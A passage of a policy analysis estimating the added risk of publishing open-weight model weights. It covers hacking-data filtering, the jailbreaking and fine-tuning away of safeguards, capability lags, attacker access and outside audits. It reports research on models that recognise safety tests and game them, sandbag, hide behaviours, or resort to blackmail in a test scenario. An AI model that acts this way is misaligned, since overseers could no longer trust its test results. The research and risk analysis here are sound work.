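Filtering out hacking skills is harder because the same knowledge helps people write and repair ordinary software. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unusually clear example because its developer, Moonshot, published a comparison with and without the filter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot said it did not want the release to extend what freely available models can do. The table gives its results on an in-house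 test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the filter, fine-tuning would have raised the score by 57.2 points. With it, the score rose by 47.7, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

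The effect on an actual attack could be larger than this suggests. If an attack needed five independent exploits in a row, each as hard as an average task in the test, the uncut model would succeed 61 percent of the time (0.905⁵) and the released model 35 percent (0.81⁵). But the predecessor would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, so the released model is still far more dangerous than Kimi K3.

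One likely reason is that general training in programming also improves hacking skills, as Z.ai said of GLM-5.3. Another is that Moonshot AI probably applied the filter late in training. The company describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the phase that follows pretraining. If it removed material only from that phase, whatever K3 learned about hacking during pretraining is still in the weights. That would make Moonshot's method quite different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and an assessor should not assume that it is equally durable.

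Whether the filter achieved its purpose depends on the baseline. The release added a great deal of capability compared with Kimi K3, but none on this test compared with DeepSeek's model, which the uncut version would have beaten by 4.8 points. Moonshot can therefore reasonably say that it avoided raising the limit, at least on its own figures. Those figures don't show how much training an attacker would need to recover the missing 9.5 points. If a little training would be enough, the assessor should base *u* on the uncut version's 90.5 percent.

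K3.1 Pro also refuses harmful requests, but testers at FAR.AI found its refusals fragile. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4 percent once the testers had bypassed its safeguards.

### Releases with little to remove

Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests even before fine-tuning. SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web reported these results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

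The American testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less harshly than SaferAI did. CAISI found that the model would help develop working exploits, but that it blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models used for comparison. It also seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. The two evaluations used different tasks, so both may be accurate, and an assessor should not treat SaferAI's result as proof that GLM-5.2 never refuses dangerous requests.

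Other models' safeguards have shown the same weakness on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from around the time Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting. UK AISI reports that safeguards largely failed to impede its evaluations of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

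For models like these, tamper resistance doesn't matter, because there are no refusals for an attacker to remove. An assessor should therefore first measure how often the released model complies with harmful requests in the relevant field, and should test how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning only if they stop a meaningful share of those requests. The lack of refusals also affects how much risk publishing the weights adds compared with offering only a public interface. If Z.ai hosts GLM-5.2 without extra filters, people who use the interface get the same answers as people who download the weights, and the interface's remaining protection comes from monitoring and account bans. If Z.ai adds good filters, publishing the weights makes a much larger difference.

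### Turning removal costs into effective access

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user. Ordinary users don't change the weights, while skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it, and the best-resourced actors have data, money and computing comparable to the original developer's. Only one team has to remove a safeguard if it shares the modified model, so it would be a mistake to set *a* by how many people in each group could remove the safeguard themselves.

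The cost to each user is therefore:

cost per user = cost of removal ÷ number of users + cost of finding and running the copy

If a team spends $10,000 on removing the safeguards and 1,000 people use its copy, removal costs $10 per user. A defence that made removal ten times as expensive would raise this to $100, but if 10,000 people used the copy, it would still be $10. Making removal harder helps mainly when it deters every team that is capable and willing to share, or when attackers have to work in secret. A small group planning a biological attack might not want to ask strangers for a modified model, and if nobody had already published one, the group would have to pay the full $10,000 itself.

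Default refusals can still matter for people who don't look for a modified copy. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about add-on filters, which still deter unsophisticated users and prevent some accidents. To include this in the estimate, an assessor can divide each group by the version of the model that its members use:

*a* = share using the shipped model × uplift it gives them + share using a modified copy × uplift it gives them

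The uplift here is a fraction of the full amount, from 0 to 1. The next table applies the formula to the opportunists in the earlier example, who cause $2 billion of harm a year and would cause another $1 billion with unrestricted use of the model. In each row, 20 percent of them do not use the model. All the figures are invented.

| Published model | Use it as shipped | Use a modified copy | *a* | Added harm |
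|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 80%, with full uplift | None | 0.80 | $0.80bn |
| Refusals, modified copy easy to find | 30%, with 0.2 of the uplift | 50%, with 0.9 | 0.51 | $0.51bn |
| Refusals, no modified copy shared | 75%, with 0.2 | 5%, with 0.9 | 0.20 | $0.20bn |
| Filtered data, no refusals | 80%, with 0.4 | None | 0.32 | $0.32bn |

The modified copies give 0.9 of the uplift because removing safeguards can damage a model slightly. The safeguards are identical in the second and third rows, but the added harm is about two and a half times as high when somebody shares a modified copy. The fourth row assumes that opportunists have trouble finding the documents the model needs. For organised groups with expert members, the figure of 0.4 should be higher.

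With the same numbers, if a modified copy appears two weeks after publication, the average *a* over the first year is 0.50, almost the same as if it had appeared at once. If it takes six months, the average falls to 0.35 and the added harm to $0.35 billion. A developer could therefore report how long a defence is likely to hold before someone shares a working copy without it, which is easier to use in an estimate than a number of training steps.

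An opportunist whom the new model refuses to help may also switch to GLM-5.2, if that model is good enough for the purpose. When the baseline *B* includes such substitutes, the new model's refusals can reduce only the extra harm that its greater ability would cause.

Tse and colleagues point out that these inputs are more uncertain for open weights than for a model behind an interface. If a developer claims that its safeguards will last, the assessor can calculate the harm twice, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming that a modified copy without them appears immediately. The difference between the results shows how much the case for release depends on unproven safeguards.

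### Repairing the safeguards of a closed model

The Next Web reports that testers from FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI has also proposed, as a minimal standard, that developers take reasonable measures against a set of easily available jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several leading models did not meet this standard in August 2026.

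Success rates for such attacks depend heavily on the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards of major models about half the time, based on developers' figures for models released up to July 2025. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 7 percent. That single-attempt rate is far too low a value of *a* for a persistent criminal.

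A jailbreak of a closed model works only until the developer blocks it. Suppose attackers find a new one every 60 days and the developer takes 14 days to find and block it. Attackers then have a working method 23 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the developer takes 45 days. If hundreds of jailbreaks work at once, blocking one may achieve very little, and the developer needs a repair that stops many of them together.

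For an open-weight model, the corresponding figure is 100 percent from the day somebody shares a working method or a modified copy. The safety advantage of an interface therefore depends on how quickly and thoroughly its developer makes repairs. A closed developer that wants a low value of *a* should be able to show its repair times, including those for jailbreaks that outsiders reported. An assessor without these records should use a wide range for the interface as well.

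## Estimating who gains access, and how much sooner

Effective access also depends on time. If a criminal group could download a rival's equally capable model in five months, publishing this one today brings the group's gain forward by five months. After that, the group would have had the capability anyway, and the harm it does belongs to the baseline. An attacker who already has a substitute, meaning another model or tool that does much the same job, gains almost nothing. For each group of attackers:

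harm added by the release = harm added per year × years until the group would have had a substitute

In the invented example of three groups, publishing the weights adds $2.28 billion of harm a year compared with offering a public interface. If every group would otherwise wait five months for a substitute, the release adds $0.95 billion in total. If no substitute ever appeared, the harm would keep accumulating. The formula assumes that the release doesn't affect how soon substitutes appear, but it might, because other developers can build on published weights.

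### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A first estimate of the wait is the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones. For hacking, the most detailed public measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their release dates with those of closed models that did about as well.

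One part of the test was 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

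The other part used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline result, a lag of four to seven months, therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

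For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have narrowed. But Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that AISI has not published the 2025 results model by model, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

AISI acknowledges other limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The results cover only hacking, and they do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

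The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, however, and these figures exclude an attacker's other expenses, such as staff. Low prices matter most to attackers who need many attempts. For $850, an attacker could buy ten range attempts with Opus or about 700 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro gets less far in each.

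*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testers at CAISI, reaches a similar result by another method. It combines scores from several tests on one scale, where 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding tests, but the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

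The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. On graduate-level science questions, which have become too easy to separate the leading models, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of its own period.

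Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In 20 of the 41 cases, on average, the American models made the browser engine run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, which Kimi K3 never achieved. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The joint assessment used only a few tests. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on ExploitBench rather than 24, so differences of two or three points mean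 little.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as the first open-weight model the company had seen complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model could do this at the end of 2025, and closed models first did it in early 2026. This implies that open-weight models lagged closed ones by roughly four to seven months on this test.

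Other measurements cover later models or more general abilities. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch's general index since January 2026. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch had estimated in October 2025, so the general gap has not narrowed as the hacking gap has. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the longest lag, though DeepSeek V4 was only five months behind on short hacking tasks.

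| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | 8 months |
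| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available in 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release |

### What a lag leaves out

Most of these figures measure the lag on the day a model came out. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it on the same index, its lag had grown to 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it. In that case, a capability just beyond Kimi K3 would have taken 195 days to appear in an open-weight model, about three times the 64-day lag measured at K3.1 Pro's release.

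A lag estimated from general ability can also be wrong for a particular dangerous capability. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, so the model may be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

The lag matters most to a developer whose model is at the closed frontier. If that developer published its weights, attackers would get the capability several months sooner. Publishing a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro would give them little that is new, unless the model is easier to run, has weaker safeguards or is unusually good at something dangerous.

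A lag is the time between two release dates, and an attacker's wait can be shorter or longer than the lag. A spy agency that steals a closed model's weights doesn't need to wait for an open-weight model. An amateur who can't run a very large model may have to wait until somebody makes a smaller version. Commey therefore treats the lag and each group's wait separately, and says that the waits remain unknown even though lags have been published.

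### Skill, money, hardware and time

To estimate these waits, an assessor needs to describe the groups of attackers more precisely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes with four or five levels each, based on research into terrorism, biological weapons and computer crime. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
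|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in AI methods |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | Institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available equipment | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
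| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

On the scale of technical sophistication, people at the second level can run a downloaded model themselves, and those at the fourth can fine-tune it. Zhang's example of a biological attacker, a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone with less than $1,000, shows how much one level can matter. Zhang places the researcher at the second level but describes somebody with little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, which fits the first. At the first level, the researcher would need someone else to host the model, so their effective access would depend on what hosting companies allow.

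Very large models also require expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, as Commey notes. At Zhang's price of about $40,000 for an Nvidia H100, 64 processors would cost about $2.6 million. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $32,000 for a week. An attacker could use fewer, but the model would run more slowly. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, whereas the ransomware group Conti spent between $1 million and $10 million on its campaigns. Conti could have bought the hardware, while most of the plotters could at best have rented it for a few days.

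Paying a hosting company for each request is much cheaper, as the $46 attempt with GLM-5.2 shows, but the company can then see what its customer is doing. High hardware costs therefore make it harder for poorer attackers to use a model privately, even if they can easily use it through a host. Smaller versions can remove this obstacle, although they are usually less capable. DeepSeek published six on the same day as its R1 model in January 2025.

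Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on how long an attacker plans. Zhang reports that in records of 272 terrorist cases, one in five attackers planned for ten days or less, though some planned for years. Somebody who acts within ten days uses whatever is available, so withholding a model can prevent that person from using it at all. A group that plans for a year can wait five months for a substitute and may still attack on schedule.

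### Ways around closed access

Attackers who want a closed model's capabilities can steal its weights, copy it, buy access through someone else's account, or wait for a rival developer to publish a similar model.

Theft gives an attacker the whole model, but probably only states and a few criminal groups could manage it. Distillation copies a closed model by training another model on its answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The copy can learn only from the answers it receives, so the closed developer's filters may keep some dangerous skills out of it. Resold accounts give access to people who would fail an identity check, but the filters still apply and the developer can close the account.

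A rival's open-weight release takes no effort from the attacker and reaches everyone at once. Governments could slow such releases. In October 2026, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If such rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing models with strong hacking skills, attackers would wait longer for a substitute, so a release by another developer would add more harm.

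Commey combines these routes by giving each a yearly rate. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years, and the rates of independent routes can be added together. Suppose that for one criminal group the rates are 0.05 for theft, 0.20 for copying, 0.30 for resold accounts and 0.40 for rival releases. The total is 0.95, which gives an average wait of just under 13 months. If closed developers stop the resale of accounts, the total falls to 0.65 and the wait rises to more than 18 months. An open release would then add more harm, because the group would otherwise have waited longer.

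The next table gives invented waiting times for the same three groups. Opportunists wait longest because they need a version that is small and easy to use.

| Group | Added harm per year | Wait for a substitute | Harm added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | $0.70bn | 12 months | $0.70bn |
| Organised groups | $1.50bn | 6 months | $0.75bn |
| States | $0.08bn | 3 months | $0.02bn |
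| All | $2.28bn | | $1.47bn |

Organised groups add more than twice as much harm per year as opportunists, but the totals are almost equal because opportunists would have waited twice as long for access.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model also delays defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Commey compares how long these defenders and skilled attackers each have to wait. If the attackers find substitutes faster, withholding the model creates a period in which they have the capability and many defenders do not.

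Commey assumes that each group acquires a substitute at a constant rate, written λ. The probability that a group still has none after *t* years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately, so the amount it adds after *t* years is:

capability added = *q* × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group. Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrations and do not come from data. Opportunists have almost no other route to the capability in this model, so their rate is close to zero. If the model is equally useful to everyone, publishing it adds the following shares of its full usefulness:

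| Group | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The 39 percent figure applies to the first anniversary of the release. Harm accumulates throughout the year, so the harm equation requires the average over the year, which is 65 percent for sophisticated attackers and 72 percent for defenders. Using 39 percent would underestimate the first year's added harm from sophisticated attackers by two-fifths.

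In Commey's model, restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers' rate is higher. A higher rate for attackers is plausible if they are willing to steal a model or break its terms of use, while a hospital needs a lawful product that it can afford. But the defenders' rate could be higher if a developer gives many defenders early access and guards its weights well. With rates of, for example, 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publishing the weights after a year would add 82 percent of the capability for attackers and only 22 percent for defenders.

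### Assumptions that could reverse the ranking

The model may be more useful to attackers than to defenders. With Commey's rates, sophisticated attackers gain more than defenders after one year if the model is at least 1.29 times as useful to them as it is to defenders. An assessor would have trouble measuring usefulness precisely enough to rule out a ratio that high.

The release can do more harm than good even if defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers. Suppose the same capability causes as much harm in sophisticated attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands. After a year, defenders have gained 11 percentage points more than these attackers. Opportunists have gained nearly 100 points, so they cancel the defenders' advantage if they do about 11 percent as much harm with the same capability as sophisticated attackers would. This calculation doesn't include any harm from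 being unable to recall the weights.

However, the assumption that opportunists have no substitute looks doubtful for hacking in late 2026. When a rival publishes a strong model, amateurs, criminal groups and hospitals can all download it on the same day. Commey's model treats the groups' waits as independent, so it leaves out such shared events. If rival releases gave every group a rate of 2 a year, the average wait would be six months, in line with the measured lags. Publishing the weights would then raise each group's chance of having access after one year by only 14 percentage points, and withholding them would no longer delay defenders more than attackers. A rate near zero is more plausible for a dangerous biological capability that every other developer has kept out of its published models.

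The basic version of the model also assumes that everyone can use the weights as soon as they are published. In a variation, Commey gives attackers and defenders each a delay before they can use them. Immediate publication then does better than a head start for selected defenders only if defenders are faster than sophisticated attackers. According to The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI thinks attackers are faster, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

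To see which assumptions matter most, Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 25 percent of the combinations where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes, and in 13 percent of those where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least misuse and 38 percent of those with the most. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Across all combinations, controlled access was best in 8 percent with narrow ranges and 32 percent with wide ones.

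An assessor should therefore work at least as hard to estimate how many opportunists a release would enable as to estimate how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Commey lists both as quantities that nobody has yet measured.

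## Counting the risks that openness lowers

Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders look for its flaws, use it in safety research and defend computer systems with it. An assessor who counts only the uplift to attackers will therefore overestimate the marginal risk. But a benefit belongs in the estimate only if it reduces harm, and only to the extent that people could not have achieved it without the release.

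### Which way openness pushes each risk

The table compares publishing the weights with offering the same model through an interface. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and nobody can stop them.

| Risk | Effect of openness | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Raises it | Users can remove safeguards and avoid monitoring | Strong on removing safeguards, weak on the resulting harm |
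| Accidents after modification | Raises it | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and flaws spread to products built on the model | Strong in experiments, few figures on real accidents |
| Undetected flaws or hidden behaviour | Makes flaws easier to find but harder to fix everywhere | More people can examine the model, but nobody can update every copy | Moderate on finding flaws, weak on fixing them |
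| Weak cyber defence | Probably lowers it | Defenders can adapt the model and run it privately | Weak, mostly companies' statements |
| Concentration of power | Probably lowers it among firms that use models, with little effect on firms that build them | Firms can build products without depending on one supplier | Mixed |
| Loss of control | Unknown | Nobody can withdraw every copy, but more researchers can study the danger | Very little |

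In this table, accidents do not belong with the risks that openness lowers, even though outside scrutiny should make a model more reliable. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few base models, one flaw can make them all fail together. Products built on a closed model share its flaws too, but the model's developer can fix all the products at once.

### What auditors can do with the weights

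An auditor can send a model requests and read its answers through an interface. Having the weights also lets the auditor retrain the model, alter it, and record its activations, the internal signals it computes while producing an answer. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) compared 258 papers that needed weights with 137 that used closed models, and sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Fine-tuning and examining internals mostly require weights, because developers of closed models offer only limited versions of them. The researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except prompting, which doesn't require weights.

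In 67 percent of the papers that needed weights, researchers fine-tuned a model, and in 27 percent they examined a model's internals. One study found that even minor edits to individual layers of a model could lead to harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. But Miller and colleagues chose these papers because the research needed weights, so the percentages don't measure how much research would stop without them. They also point out that closed developers could offer much deeper access through their interfaces, although companies have commercial reasons not to.

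Access to activations matters most when a model's answers are misleading. Some models recognise safety tests and behave better during them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that people who monitor only a model's outputs will miss this if the model doesn't mention that it recognises the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a possible remedy, which is to add a fixed adjustment, called a steering vector, to the activations. This made a specially trained model behave during a test as it would in ordinary use.

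It is less clear how much such access improves a whole audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the behaviour per attempt. The table shows how often a guess was right.

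| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied prompts in plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and many answers begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat and a steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models, but made little difference on harder ones. The best tool required the ability to send text outside the usual chat format, but no access to activations. A closed developer could give selected auditors that ability without publishing anything.

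Most of these researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic favours keeping frontier models closed. But the researchers ran the experiment on an open-weight model and published all 56 versions, so anyone can check the result.

*AuditBench* also provides an argument for wide access. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it also had reports from Petri, an automated testing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the habit of deferring in 41. Many outsiders using different methods may therefore catch flaws that a single team would miss, even if none of them is better than that team overall.

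Auditors who are allowed to retrain a model can find abilities that prompting misses, though retraining doesn't make detection reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors had to decide which of five models were concealing abilities. Retraining exposed hidden ability that prompting had missed, but the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that five models are too few to estimate the detection rate.

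### What outside access has found

AISI, the British institute that measured the capability lag, says that some of its Model Transparency team's research requires access to model weights. According to AISI's 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, in this research the team identified open-weight models that game tests of their behaviour. It also reproduced emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks begins to misbehave in other ways.

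One of AISI's experiments exposed a weakness in a closed developer's safety tests. Anthropic had used steering vectors to make Claude Opus 4.6 less aware of being tested, with vectors on unrelated subjects as controls. AISI repeated the method on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5, in a fictional scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, a control vector about whether a book was on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail as much as a vector designed to make the model less aware of the test.

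The unrelated vectors were therefore a poor baseline. AISI's team still thought that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real gaming of tests, but advised caution about safety claims based on steering. Outsiders could not have run this check through Anthropic's interface. The reduction in harm depends on whether developers improve their tests as a result, which nobody has measured.

Outside testing is also useful when a developer has published few safety results. Dombrowski and colleagues found that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1, and Casper and colleagues note that publishing R1's weights enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. More recently, Neo Research measured how often models recognised a test of misaligned behaviour and adjusted their answers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of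 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An assessor shouldn't credit openness with every discovery about an open-weight model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks with prompts, which can also be sent through an interface without access to the weights. Outsiders found the flattery and encouragement of self-harm in OpenAI's GPT-4o without its weights, and OpenAI could then withdraw the faulty version for everyone.

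### How much research depends on open models

No study has counted how much safety research needs open weights, but two large surveys cover research in general. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those published since 2023, 53.6 percent used at least one open-weight language model and 47.8 percent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with many papers using both.

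*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers 157,446 papers from all fields. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models appeared in 87.2 percent of the papers that used several model families and in 44 percent of those that used only one. The second figure is better evidence of what researchers choose when they need only one family, since people who compare models tend to include both open and closed ones.

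Openness also makes research easier to verify later. Dong and colleagues found that about a third of the papers using major closed models relied on at least one that its developer had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, all the major closed models they used had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official interface. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can still run it, so an auditor can use it to check an old safety claim.

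These figures support keeping capable open models available, but they are weak evidence of the value of publishing one more. The median size of the open-weight models in these papers was only 8 billion parameters, and researchers already have many models of that size. A new release adds most when researchers want to study behaviour that weaker models don't show. For example, Neo Research attributed DeepSeek V4 Pro's low rate of gaming tests to its weaker reasoning, so studying such gaming may require a model near the frontier.

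### Putting a value on a discovered flaw

Finding a flaw reduces harm only if people then fix it. An assessor can write the expected benefit as:

benefit = probability that somebody finds the flaw × probability that users adopt the fix × harm avoided

Suppose a model that writes software has a hidden tendency to insert insecure code, which would cause $100 million of damage over the next year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the fix arrives at once and that each user causes the same amount of harm. The next table uses two success rates from *AuditBench* as the chances of finding the flaw. The other figures are invented.

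| Access | Chance of finding the flaw | Share of users who get the fix | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 58% | 50% | $29.0 million |
| Ordinary interface | 35.5% | 95% | $33.7 million |
| Interface, with freer prompting for vetted auditors | 58% | 95% | $55.1 million |

Publishing the weights makes the flaw more likely to be found than ordinary interface access does, but it prevents less harm because the fix reaches fewer users. Publishing would prevent more harm than interface access if more than 58 percent of users adopted the fix. Hosting companies could help by updating the copies they run, but the developer can't make other users install the fix. No credible general figure exists for how many users of open-weight models install fixes, so an assessor should test a wide range of adoption rates.

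Discovering a flaw can also cause harm, because attackers may read about it and exploit unrepaired copies. If there is a 20 percent chance of this causing another $50 million in damage, the $29 million benefit falls to $19 million. An attack that researchers develop on an open model may also work on closed models. In one paper in Miller and colleagues' sample, researchers used a model's internals to make images that controlled its answers more than 80 percent of the time. Publishing such a method can help other developers strengthen their models, but it can also help attackers who get to those models first.

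The success rates from *AuditBench* are only a starting point, because they come from behaviours that researchers planted. A real flaw may be harder to find, or it may show up in ordinary use. The chance of discovery also depends on the number of auditors. If publication attracts enough of them to raise that chance to 90 percent, the benefit in the first row rises to $45 million.

### What vetted access would have achieved

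The marginal benefit of publishing the weights is the difference between rows of the table. It is –$4.7 million relative to the ordinary interface and –$26.1 million relative to good vetted access. But the last row assumes that the auditors have enough time and permission to do the work. If they could check for only half of the possible flaws, the expected benefit of vetted access would be $27.6 million, slightly less than that of publication.

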